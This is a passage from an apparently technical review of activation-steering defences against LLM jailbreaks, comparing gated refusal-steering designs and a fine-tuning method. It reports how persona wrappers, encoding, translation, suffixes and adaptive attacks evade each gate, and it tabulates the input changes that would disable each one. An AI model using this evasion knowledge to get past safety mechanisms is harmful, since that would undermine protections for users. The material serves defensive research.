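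The table can't show whether a larger gap helps, because the models also differ in many other ways. In both OLMo and NeuralDaredevil, the gate reads the condition at layer 8 of 32, yet adding it lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7 percentage points in OLMo and 16 in NeuralDaredevil.

Lee and colleagues don't report a cosine between the condition vector and the refusal vector at any layer. Even if they did, a cosine between vectors from different layers wouldn't show whether the condition signal feeds into the refusal direction. A better check on Hermes 2 Pro would be to add a small amount of the condition vector at layer 7, measure the resulting change at layer 15, and take the cosine between that change and the refusal vector there. A value near 1 would mean that the model carries the condition signal into the refusal direction, so the eight-layer gap would do little to separate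 the two.

### Harm in the middle, refusal at the end

The best evidence for separating the two by depth comes from Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its 19 layers (numbered 0 to 18) send each token to 6 of 128 small networks.

Kompella and Mahajan took the harm and refusal directions from different tokens and different contrasts. The harm direction is the difference of means between harmful requests and matched benign ones, measured in the prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between refusals and compliant replies, measured at the point where the model refuses or complies.

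The absolute cosine between them was at most 0.10 at every layer. The change that accompanies refusal grew with depth, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Part of this growth is probably due to scale, since activations at layer 18 are unusually long.

The harm direction separated refused from answered cases best at layer 9, where their average scores differed by 0.95 standard deviations. Kompella and Mahajan call this a weak detection signal. If the scores followed normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the averages would sort about 68% of cases correctly. But this compares refused cases with answered ones, so it doesn't give the error rate of a gate that must tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

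They then tested whether the harm signal causes the refusal. They added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and applied the model's output step to the activation at each later layer to track the log-probability of a refusal word.

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

At layer 10 the refusal word became about 5.5 times as likely, but by the output it was less likely than without steering. Kompella and Mahajan estimate that the gain decays over about two layers, though it was nearly intact at layer 12 and mostly gone by layer 14. Adding the direction at several layers in one pass made the gain last only a layer or two longer, and adding it at layer 15 alone had no effect.

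Adding the same direction at layer 10 for every generated token had a much larger effect. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the benign ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm direction therefore causes refusal even though it is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction at every layer, which is another reason not to treat a small cosine as evidence of independence.

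CAST keeps adding its vector throughout the reply, so the fading of a single injection doesn't count against it. The fading does matter when choosing which layer to steer. In a sweep over layers, repeated steering produced refusals on 87% of the harmful requests at layer 5, 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14, in the late layers where the refusal takes its final form.

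There is little room for a gap between the layer where the gate reads the condition and the layer where steering is applied, because the harm signal is clearest around layers 9 to 11 and steering loses much of its effect after layer 10. A gate placed where the signal is clear leaves a layer or two in which steering still works well. A gate at layer 2 leaves plenty of room, but the activations there still reflect surface features of the text, such as its language. A probe identified which of six languages a prompt was in with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1 and 40% at layer 11.

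A different intervention might relax this constraint. Halving the output of the last layer's attention block, which normally makes refusal less likely, made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only one of 35 benign ones. It also raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by 9%. A gate that applied this intervention could read the condition almost anywhere in the network, though Kompella and Mahajan did not test it with a gate.

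*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar order in models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and audio. The best layer for steering came before the layer where probes reached their full accuracy, which is a problem for a design that has to read the condition before it steers. But the effective layers vary. Steering only the first half of the layers almost completely failed to change refusal on the smaller models in *Selective Steering* (2026), whereas steering at layer 5 of 19 worked well on Sarvam. The methods also differ, since *Selective Steering* rotates activations to remove refusal and Kompella and Mahajan added a vector to cause it. A builder would have to repeat the sweep on each model.

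The Sarvam study also has limits as evidence about jailbreaks. It used plain requests and their translations. Kompella and Mahajan didn't repeat the tests of steering during generation on the second model they examined, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also wrote refusal late. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before answering, which may be part of why repeated steering works so much better than a single injection.

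Wang and colleagues' measurements left open whether translation also weakens the harmfulness signal in the prompt itself. In the translations tested on Sarvam, it did. The English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.9 with those of the Indian languages, but the distance between harmful and benign averages was 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the others. If a builder set the threshold halfway between the English averages, it would be 18.7 above the benign one. Assuming benign prompts score the same in every language, translated harmful prompts would average about 20 to 22.5 above them on the English direction. This is barely over the threshold, and many of the prompts would fall below it.

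### What an early gate measures

An early gate relies mostly on wording, and harmfulness becomes easier to detect in later layers. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a harmfulness probe at each layer on a dataset that included attacks, and accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) projected 500 harmful and benign prompts onto a harm direction, and the average for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from changes in the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Its signal was strongest at about 50% to 85% of the network's depth, a range that CAST's search excludes nearly all of.

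Some of CAST's other conditions read at very early layers. The one for crime planning reads at layer 3 of 32 on both Hermes 2 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompts were everyday instructions that GPT-4o had rewritten to mention crime explicitly, such as a request for three steps in a heist. Words like "heist" would be enough to sort prompts of this kind, so searching by F1 score does not favor a layer that represents intent.

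In Llama 3.1 8B, the first half of the network also includes the layers around layer 12, where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions to be most similar.

Reading the condition at a later layer doesn't necessarily stop it from relying on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes on the first, middle and last layers. All of them did well on data like their training data and much worse on unfamiliar data. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words. If the training prompts differ mainly in vocabulary, a probe can learn the vocabulary at any layer.

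An early gate could still help against oddly phrased attacks. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far prompts deviate from normal activity at each layer. Adversarial suffixes and persona templates deviated most at layers 0 to 5, role-play prompts at layers 3 to 12, and plain harmful requests at layers 12 to 23. A detector for odd phrasing could therefore catch some jailbreaks early. CAST would need a second condition for this, trained on different data, because a condition vector computed from plain harmful and harmless prompts is built without examples of such phrasing.

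### When a gap would help

Whether an early gate still works under a jailbreak depends on where the attack takes effect. Suppose a plain harmful prompt scores 3 on refusal at the reading layer, and the layers between there and the steering layer raise the score to 8. The gate opens at 2. If a jailbreak stops those layers from raising the score, it stays at 3 and the model would answer without steering, but the gate still opens. If a jailbreak instead rewords the request so that the early score is 0 and the later layers add nothing, the gate stays closed and the model answers.

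The gap protects against the first kind of attack but not the second. Semantic rewriting probably belongs to the second kind, since Chua and colleagues found that it lowered the harmfulness score from the first layers. The gap may also help little in some models. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) reports that in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, a concept's direction persists through the later layers once it has formed, so erasing it at any of those layers suppresses the concept about equally. Those are older models and the concepts were not refusal, but if a refusal direction persisted in the same way, reading it at two of those layers would give nearly the same result.

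The distance between the reading layer and the steered layers can have only a limited effect. As long as the gate reads the stream before the vector is added, moving the steered layers can't change which prompts the gate misses or which prompts the unsteered model answers. So on a fixed set of attacks, the overlap between the gate's misses and the model's own failures depends only on the reading layer. The choice of steered layers matters for the prompts that open the gate, because steering may fail to produce a refusal on some of them.

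This means a controlled experiment needs fairly few runs. An experimenter can keep the same condition vector and refusal vector throughout, and run each attack once without steering to record the condition score at every layer. They can then run it with the gate forced open, once for each candidate steering layer. Combining the records gives the outcome for every pair of condition and steering layers, without a separate run for each pair.

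For a fair comparison, each reading layer needs a threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate on harmless prompts, and each steering layer needs a strength that gives the same refusal rate on plain harmful ones. Otherwise a pair of layers could do better because its gate is more accurate or its steering is stronger. A vector from one layer may mean something else at another, so the experiment should also be repeated with vectors extracted at each layer. Attacks tuned to the defence would need new runs for every pair, because the attacker would adapt to each.

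No published study appears to have varied the depth of the layer where the condition is read relative to the layer where steering is applied. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested a design that reads at one layer and steers at a later one, but did not vary their relative depth, and has since withdrawn support for the results because of errors in the evaluation code. Mitra also argues, independently of those results, that a gate at any single layer misses an input whose activation looks benign at that layer. This is nearly true by definition, but it applies at every depth, so it gives no reason to prefer an earlier layer.

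The closest experiment varies the reading layer but doesn't use steering. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained linear probes at layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna and Llama 2, two 7-billion-parameter chat models with 32 layers each. They set each probe's threshold to block about 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. The layer 8 probe is about as deep as CAST's gate on Hermes 2 Pro. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each probe blocked.

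| Harmful prompts | Vicuna, layer 8 | Vicuna, layer 16 | Llama 2, layer 8 | Llama 2, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21% | 89% | 44% | 94% |
| With an adversarial suffix | 0% | 22% | 0% | 93% |
| With fluent framing tuned against the probe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The early probe did worse on plain prompts and blocked no attacks. It separated two collections of harmless prompts better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones. On Vicuna, a randomly chosen prompt from one harmless collection outscored one from the other 87% of the time, while a harmful prompt outscored a benign one only 64% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the early probe is largely a topic detector. Requiring prompts to pass both probes didn't help on Vicuna either. 75% of tuned attacks succeeded, compared with 73% for the layer 16 probe alone and 74% with no defence.

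The 49% on Llama 2 overstates the probe's benefit, because the probe mostly blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed examined blocked prompts from 48 requests, and the attack on the undefended model had succeeded on only one of those requests. They also ran 800 attack prompts from all their searches through the layer 16 probe. It blocked 514, but the attacks that succeeded were almost exactly those that succeeded without it. Coupled failure would explain this pattern, but so would the simpler possibility that some requests are hard to get answered under any attack. The difficulty of the request accounted for about a third of the association between the defences' failures on Llama 2 and 71% on Vicuna.

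## Reading the condition in another subspace or at another token

A gate can also measure something other than the refusal direction at a similar depth. This can be a second direction, the part of an activation that benign prompts don't use, the output of a trained classifier, or activations from the reply instead of the prompt. The choice determines which changes to the input would prevent steering.

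### A gate that measures the vector it adds

The simplest design to compare these with uses one vector for both jobs. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, built such a defence for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At each layer they took harmful prompts only, and subtracted the mean activation of those the model answers from the mean of those it refuses:

v = μ(refused harmful) − μ(answered harmful)

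The gate computes the cosine between v and the prompt's last-token activation at every layer, averages these cosines, and opens if the average is above zero. The code then adds v at a single layer, along with a second vector that encourages the model to explain its refusal and suggest something safe. The strength depends on the position in the reply and not on the gate's score. At token i of at most 512, the refusal vector has the strength

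λ(i) = λ(0) · (1 − √(i/512))

so it falls to half by token 128, while the second vector grows stronger.

The code adds refusal only when a prompt already resembles those the model refuses. On plain prompts, the gate opened for 76.5% of the harmful ones on Llama and 80.6% on Qwen, with few false alarms. Yet the defence produced no extra refusals. Unsteered Llama refused about 85% of the 1,345 harmful test prompts, and Llama with the defence refused about 84%. Raising the refusal strength by a third and halving the strength of the second vector increased the defended model's refusal rate to only 87.2%. The shared gate in the earlier worked example behaved the same way.

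Kwon and colleagues, though, wanted better refusals rather than more of them. On AdvBench, the share of replies that both refuse and offer an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. A gate that opens when the model is about to refuse works well for that purpose but poorly as a jailbreak defence.

They also compared their gate with CAST's and Latent Guard's on data not used to build any of the three. CAST's gate opened on many maths problems, Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts, and the refusal vector separated harmful from harmless prompts most consistently. This supports using the shared direction on plain requests, but the comparison included no jailbreaks.

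### AdaSteer steers harder when the refusal score is lower

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, reversed the relation between score and strength. They use the same refusal contrast and add a second one:

d(refuse) = μ(refused harmful) − μ(answered harmful)

d(benign) = μ(answered benign) − μ(answered harmful)

They call the second vector the harmfulness direction, although it points away from harm. Each contrast varies one property and holds the other fixed, so the labels are better supported than they would be if both directions came from a single mixed contrast. However, the set of answered harmful prompts was small, with 15 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 13 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5 for Gemma 2 9B.

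The code scores each prompt on both vectors, measuring from the mean of the answered harmful prompts, and converts each score into a steering strength with a straight line. On Llama, the strength of the refusal steering is

λ(refuse) = −0.02 × score − 1.2, kept between 0.08 and 0.22

The slope is negative on all three models, so inputs that lie further in the direction opposite to refusal get more steering. The table gives averages for prompts that unsteered Llama answers. In the last two columns, a high score means the prompt looks benign, and the strength refers to a second term that pushes the model towards answering.

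| Prompts the model answers | Refusal score | Refusal strength | Benign score | Compliance strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by automatically optimised fluent text | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreaks by encoding | −72.2 | 0.20 | −12.8 | 0.10 |
| Jailbreaks by rare language | −68.9 | 0.17 | −14.7 | 0.07 |
| Jailbreaks by rewriting and nesting in a task | −65.1 | 0.13 | −25.6 | −0.11 |
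| Jailbreaks by adversarial suffix | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| Everyday requests | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| Harmless questions with alarming words | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

Most of these jailbreaks score lower along the refusal direction than everyday requests do. On Gemma, all seven attack classes had lower average scores than all three benign sets. A gate that triggered steering on high scores would have steered the everyday requests and let the jailbreaks through.

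The reversal works only over a short range. On Llama, the line reaches its upper limit at a score of −71 and its lower limit at −64, so a jailbreak at −100 gets no more steering than one at −71. Zhao, Guo and colleagues set the limits because extreme strengths can break the model's output. Suffix jailbreaks on Gemma are an exception to the pattern, because they had the lowest average score but received less steering than any other class. A wide spread in their scores could explain this, since the limits cut off the extremes.

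A low refusal score isn't enough to justify steering, because harmless prompts have low scores too. In the earlier worked example, the model refuses at a score of 6, and a harmless prompt scores 1. If steering raises every lower score to 6, the model refuses a jailbreak that scores 3, but it also refuses the harmless prompt. AdaSteer's compliance term has to undo the harmless prompt's refusal. If it subtracts 5 from the scores of prompts that look benign, the harmless prompt returns to 1 and the model answers it. The model also answers any jailbreak that looks benign along the second direction, since a jailbreak that starts at 3 is raised to 6 and then lowered to 1.

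The compliance term doesn't add a second direction to the activations. Zhao, Guo and colleagues project d(benign) onto d(refuse) and use the result as their compliance vector, which makes it a multiple of d(refuse). At each layer, the whole intervention is therefore

h′ = h + [λ(refuse) + λ(comply) · (d(refuse)·d(benign))] · d(refuse)

AdaSteer reverses the sign of the compliance vector if adding it fails to make the model more compliant. Canesse and colleagues, who reimplemented AdaSteer, likewise describe this part as counteracting the refusal vector. AdaSteer thus reads the activation along two directions but moves it along only one, up or down. Lowering a prompt's refusal score alone doesn't disable AdaSteer, but making the prompt look benign does. In Chua and colleagues' measurements on Llama, semantic rewriting and code-based obfuscation both had roughly that effect.

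In Zhao, Guo and colleagues' own tests on seven classes of jailbreak, the full method raised the average share of jailbreaks that failed from 41.4% to 91.7% on Qwen and from 30.3% to 85.9% on Gemma. Without the refusal term, the shares were 46.0% and 56.6%. Removing the compliance term had little effect on Llama's resistance to jailbreaks, but the model then answered only 74.4% of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 97.8% for the full method.

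Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that the second score barely separates jailbreaks from benign prompts on Qwen, and they relied on further tuning to compensate. When Kwon and colleagues ran AdaSteer on the same model, refusals of plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench fell from 95% to 71%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.9% to 7.4%. On Llama, where the score separates the groups well, GSM8K accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. Part of the damage on Qwen may come from how Kwon and colleagues set up AdaSteer, a rival method, but an unreliable benign score would cause errors in both directions.

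### AlphaSteer reduces to one score and one vector

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, start from benign prompts and look for the parts of activation space that these prompts leave nearly empty. They collect benign activations as the columns of a matrix H(b), decompose H(b)H(b)ᵀ, and keep the directions along which benign activations have almost no size. The matrix P projects any activation onto those directions, so Ph is close to zero for benign prompts. The steering rule is

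h′ = h + λΔPh

They fit the matrix Δ by regularised least squares so that ΔPh is close to the refusal vector r for malicious prompts. There is no threshold, but benign prompts should get almost no steering and malicious ones the full vector.

The formula looks as if AlphaSteer could add a different vector to each prompt, but it can't. The target of the regression is the same vector r for every malicious prompt. If there are N such prompts, the matrix of targets is R = r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of N ones. The solution for Δ begins with R:

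Δ = R H(m)ᵀ P (P H(m) H(m)ᵀ P + aP)⁺

where H(m) holds the malicious activations, a sets the regularisation and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Since R = r1ᵀ, everything after r multiplies out to a single row vector wᵀ, so Δ = rwᵀ. With q = Pw, the steering rule becomes

h′ = h + λ(q·h)r

AlphaSteer computes a score along the direction q and adds r in proportion to it. The regression sets q so that the score is near 1 for the malicious training prompts, while the projection keeps it near 0 for benign ones. A prompt that scores 0.3 gets 30% of r, and a negative score steers the model away from refusal.

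An attack avoids steering if its activation h lies inside the benign subspace, where Ph = 0. It also avoids steering if h lies well outside that subspace but Ph is orthogonal to w. The method therefore responds to activations whose component outside the benign subspace resembles those of the malicious training prompts, rather than to unfamiliar activations in general. It doesn't guarantee that q and r are independent, so a rewrite that weakens the model's own refusal may or may not lower the score on q.

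*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a single number to decide how much to steer at each token. It argues that such a scalar gate is easy to inspect, whereas AlphaSteer's behaviour comes from three estimation steps that are hard to interpret. AlphaSteer's estimation is harder to follow, but its result at each layer is also a single scalar.

Sheng and colleagues tested seven jailbreak methods on 100 harmful questions. The share of attacks that failed rose from 20.6% to 97.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 24.7% to 98.2% on Gemma 2 9B. GSM8K accuracy on Qwen fell from 96% to 95%. When they instead added r to every prompt, all the attacks on Qwen failed, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 1%.

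The always-on condition also tests the detector, because it shows what the vector can do when it is applied to every prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unsteered model refused none of the jailbreaks that encode the request. The always-on vector stopped 100% of them, and AlphaSteer stopped 63%. If the steering strengths were comparable, the vector could have stopped the remaining 37% too, but the encoding left their scores on q too low.

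### Trained classifiers as gates

A builder can also train a classifier on the activations instead of looking for a meaningful direction. *SafeSwitch* (2025) trains two small neural networks on a model's internal states. One predicts whether the request is unsafe and the other whether the model will comply, and together the predictions indicate whether the reply will be unsafe. If so, the code replaces the model's output layer with a copy fine-tuned on refusals that include explanations, rather than adding a vector.

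When a persona prompt lowers the refusal signal, the model becomes more likely to comply, so the second classifier should make *SafeSwitch* more likely to act rather than less. An attack would have to make the request look safe, or make compliance look unlikely while the model complies. However, *SafeSwitch* works only if both predictions are right.

Kwon and colleagues found that, on plain requests, SafeSwitch made Llama refuse 99.6% of AdvBench prompts and all JailbreakBench prompts, with almost no loss in maths performance. But it also lowered the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models answered, from 93.6% to 78.8% for Llama and from 96.8% to 74.4% for Qwen. The classifier trained to detect unsafe requests seems to have also learned some of their vocabulary.

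*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026) presents the most thoroughly tested defence. It mainly studies Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. The detector is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and it scores each prompt once. If the score exceeds the threshold, the code adds the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts throughout the reply.

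The probe's weights and the added vector have to be different directions, because the probe's direction identifies harm well but doesn't control refusal when amplified. The vector comes from contrasting harmful prompts with everyday Alpaca instructions, whereas the probe learns to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound alarming, which prevents it from relying on alarming words alone. On pairs matched for wording and structure, the probe ranked the harmful prompt above the benign one 99% of the time, while a classifier limited to surface features did so 54% of the time. When the researchers held out the hardest category of prompts from training, the probe's figure fell to 78%.

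The table gives attack success before and after the defence, with 200 harmful prompts in each condition and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Class of jailbreak | Undefended | Gated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0% | 5.0% (2.7 to 9.0) |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% (24.1 to 36.7) |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% (12.0 to 22.3) |

Steering without the detector gave the same three success rates, but the model refused 86% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 12% with the detector and 12% without any defence. The detector therefore missed few, if any, of the attacks that the vector could have stopped. This is close to what separating the trigger from the intervention should achieve. The vector failed to stop 60 of the 200 persona prompts. A standard refusal message would have worked better on any of these that the detector flagged. Suppressing a persona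 direction as well reduced the persona success rate to 17.5%, but the same fix failed on two other architectures.

The refusal vector worked better when it was estimated from layer outputs than from the residual stream. Under prefix injection, the layer-output vector left attack success at 6% on Falcon-Mamba and 15% on Mistral 7B. The residual-stream vector left it at 100% and 48%, largely because the text broke down. Where the vector was added made little difference. Adding the layer-output vector to the residual stream gave 6% and 23%, with intervals that overlap those for adding it at the layer output. A builder whose steering produces gibberish might therefore try re-estimating the vector before changing where it is added.

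### An attacker who knows the detector

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* also tested attackers who optimise a suffix against the defence. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and attack success was 1% instead of 15%. Zero misses in 100 prompts is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 4% for this kind of attack.

The same attack did weaken the detector on a transformer. In another adaptive test, optimising against the full defence raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%, whereas optimising against the always-on vector failed. So the attacker gained by evading the detector rather than overpowering the vector. This supports the earlier conclusion that a separate direction helps only to the extent that the condition is hard to evade.

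Existing jailbreaks can be enough to stop the detector from firing. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, it fired on every plain harmful prompt but on none of them inside a common persona wrapper. On both transformers and a hybrid model, detectors trained only on plain prompts fired on every *benign* prompt inside a jailbreak wrapper, because they had learned to classify the wrapper itself as harmful. Adding wrapped benign prompts to the training data fixed this everywhere except at one location in the hybrid model. An evaluation without such prompts can't distinguish a detector that recognises wrappers from one that recognises harmful requests.

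### Why published comparisons with CAST disagree

AdaSteer and AlphaSteer both report large gains over CAST, but their CAST baselines differ greatly. On Gemma 2 9B, AdaSteer reports that 34.1% of jailbreaks failed with CAST, compared with 30.3% without a defence. AlphaSteer reports 73.0% with CAST and 24.7% without a defence. The two tests used mostly the same attacks, but CAST stopped none of the encoded requests in AdaSteer's test and 80% in AlphaSteer's.

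The maths results explain at least part of the difference. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST reduced Gemma's GSM8K accuracy from 79% to zero, which they attribute to the gate mistaking maths problems for malicious prompts. Their gate opened easily, for both jailbreaks and maths problems. In the AdaSteer comparison, CAST did not reduce the quality of Gemma's everyday answers, and its gate probably stayed closed on most jailbreaks. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, CAST also reduced maths accuracy, to 0.4% on Llama and 1.1% on Qwen.

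Neither version tests the shared direction fairly. A fair comparison needs equal false-alarm rates, as with the choice of reading layer, and here the benign prompts must include maths, code and other text far from the training data.

The table sets out the five designs. "Informed attackers" are those who optimise their input against the defence.

| Design | What it reads | What it changes | Does strength depend on the score? | Input change that could disable it | Tested against informed attackers? |
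|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTSTEER | Average cosine with the refusal vectors | Adds the refusal vector and one for safe alternatives | No, it follows a schedule | A lower refusal score | No, plain requests only |
| AdaSteer | Scores on a refusal and a harmfulness direction | Moves the activation along the refusal direction | Yes, it rises as the refusal score falls, within limits | Looking benign on the harmfulness direction | No |
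| AlphaSteer | Score on one direction in the space benign prompts leave empty | Adds the refusal vector | Yes, in proportion | A score near zero on that direction | Not in its main experiments |
| SafeSwitch | Two classifiers, for unsafe requests and for compliance | Replaces the output layer | No | Fooling either classifier | Not established |
| Falcon-Mamba gate | Linear probe on a layer's output | Adds the refusal vector | No | Fooling the probe | Yes |

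### Mitra's argument about benign references

All these designs read the prompt, and Mitra argues that a whole family of them has a blind spot that no tuning can remove. The argument, from June 2026, concerns gates that measure how close an activation h is to a benign reference B. The reference may be a cone around an average direction, a subspace, or the null space that AlphaSteer uses. Such a gate intervenes only if

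closeness(h, B) < τ

If an attack produces an activation with closeness of at least τ at the layer the gate reads, the gate doesn't intervene. Checking again at every token doesn't help as long as the activations keep looking benign.

In a November 2026 note, Mitra withdraws support for the paper's experiments but adds that the theoretical claim doesn't depend on them. This is right for the conditional claim. For AlphaSteer, it follows because if Ph = 0, then λΔPh = 0 and h′ = h.

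But the conditional claim doesn't establish that any attack meets the condition. To show that some do, Mitra's proof sketch cites a proposition about attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply. According to the proposition, these attacks make the gate classify the activation as benign. The proposition summarizes experiments that are among the withdrawn results. Without it, the argument shows that a certain kind of input would get through, but not whether anyone can produce one that still obtains harmful help.

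The sketch has a second gap. It allows for attacks whose activation lies outside the benign reference, where AlphaSteer's learned correction points the wrong way. Such an attack might succeed, but we couldn't conclude that the gate does nothing, because the correction would still be an intervention.

In a transformer, text placed after the user's instruction can't alter the activation at the instruction's last token, which is where Latent Guard reads. If its score opens a gate on the plain request, the gate also opens when the attacker supplies the start of the reply. A gate that reads the last token before generation has no such guarantee, because the supplied text changes which token that is. Which token the gate reads matters more here than whether it runs before or during the reply. Even when the gate opens, the refusal vector still has to overcome a reply that has already begun to comply.

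### Reading the condition during the reply

To address the blind spot, Mitra proposes reading the activations of the first few generated tokens with a linear probe and stopping the reply if they look harmful. The paper incorrectly presents this as the contrapositive of the blind-spot claim. That claim is that an input inside the reference gets through, so its contrapositive is that an input the gate catches lies outside the reference, which has nothing to do with timing. A probe on the reply also classifies some activations as benign, so it misses any harmful reply whose activations fall in that region.

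The better reason for reading the reply is that an attacker has less control over it. An attacker can disguise the request, but a useful answer has to contain the harmful content, and the model has to represent that content to write it. Chua and colleagues found that harm signals partly return during the reply, which fits this explanation, though least well for code-based obfuscation. The first tokens of the reply may be too early to read, because many replies open with a stock phrase.

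With Mitra's results withdrawn, there is little direct evidence that a gate of this kind stops jailbreaks. Kwon and colleagues come closest to testing the principle. In one variant of their method, the code measures the activation's cosine with the refusal vector at every generated token. Both steering vectors stay at their initial strengths until the cosine is positive, and then the refusal vector gets weaker and the vector for safe alternatives gets stronger.

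When activations from the reply controlled steering, 83 of 100 replies to plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench both refused and offered an alternative, compared with 80 under the fixed schedule. On another 100 requests, the figures were 97 and 96. Differences this small could be chance. Still, the experiment shows that a builder can control steering this way without making the results worse, at least when the prompt isn't a jailbreak.

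Kwon and colleagues also followed the refusal score through 200 steered replies, measuring it at each token before the steering was applied. The score began at about 0.08 to 0.10 as the model wrote its refusal, crossed zero near token 25, and settled at about −0.05 while the model suggested alternatives. At token 25 the refusal vector still had 78% of its initial strength, so the score probably fell more because of what the model was writing than because the vector had weakened. A low refusal score in the middle of a reply therefore doesn't mean that the reply is harmful, and a gate that treated it as an alarm would interrupt many safe answers.

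A gate that reads harmfulness instead has a different problem, because tokens generated after a flagged prompt also score as harmful. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* therefore decides once per prompt. A gate that rechecked each token would keep triggering and push all such replies towards refusal. If the score at a reply token still reflects the prompt, it can't distinguish harmful from safe answers to the same request. An experimenter could test whether a probe reads the reply itself by checking whether it separates safe and harmful replies to the same jailbreaks.

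Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a gate wrongly opens at one token in a thousand and the errors are independent, it will open at least once in 26% of benign replies of 300 tokens. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold chosen for a single check would still be too loose. Averaging the activations over a fixed window and checking once avoids this problem but misses harm that appears after the window ends.

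The user may already have seen more of the reply if the check comes later. A service can withhold the text until the check is complete, but this delays every reply by the length of the window. If the defence uses steering, a late check also means that the vector has to redirect an answer that has already begun. Stopping the reply and returning a standard refusal instead doesn't depend on the refusal direction.

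## Training the two directions to activate together

The designs so far try to have the gate read a signal that an attack doesn't lower. Chua and colleagues instead fine-tune the model so that harmfulness and refusal both activate on harmful inputs, a method they call HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They reason that activation along either direction should then cause refusal, so a jailbreak would have to suppress both. On Llama, two of the three classes of jailbreak they measured left either the harmfulness score or the refusal score high in the prompt.

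HARC changes the model through LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights. It has no gate and adds no vector while the model runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters have about 1% as many parameters as the model.

### The losses

At each selected layer, the training code measures two cosines:

p(harm) = cos(activation at the last instruction token, harmfulness direction)

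p(refusal) = cos(activation at a template token after the instruction, refusal direction)

For a harmful prompt, the loss is

L(harmful) = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

with a margin m of 0.5. Each term falls to zero once its cosine reaches 0.5, so training stops pushing there. For a harmless prompt, the loss is

L(harmless) = max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal))

which penalises any positive cosine. The code applies the same pair of losses to the reply, using the activation averaged over the first 32 reply tokens and the two directions extracted from replies.

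Two more terms act on the model's output. A cross-entropy term trains the model to write a refusal after a harmful prompt. A KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmless conversations have moved from the original model's, and penalises the difference. The total is

L = L(prompt) + L(reply) + 10 · L(KL) + L(refusal text)

The large weight on the KL term is there because general ability is the easiest thing to damage in fine-tuning.

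Despite the method's name, HARC's loss has no term that links the two signals. For a harmful prompt, the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on only one cosine. A prompt with cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 has the same loss, 0.4, as one with cosines of 0.2 and 0.4. A term such as max(0, p(harm) − p(refusal)) would link the signals by penalising cases where the model registers harm but doesn't move towards refusal.

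This leaves open what the model does when the signals disagree. After successful training, both signals are high on every harmful example and low on every harmless one, so refusing when *either* signal is high fits the examples just as well as refusing only when *both* are. The argument for HARC holds only if the model follows the first rule.

The reply term has a related gap. Chua and colleagues introduced it for cases where the model detects harm only after it has started writing a reply. But they pair the harmful training prompts with refusals, so the term apparently trains only on replies that already refuse. Training may therefore never teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

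### Choosing layers and updating directions

HARC trains only a few layers at a time. For each layer, the code computes

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)|) × (1 − |cos(harm in reply, refusal in reply)|) × |cos(harm, harm in reply)| × |cos(refusal, refusal in reply)|

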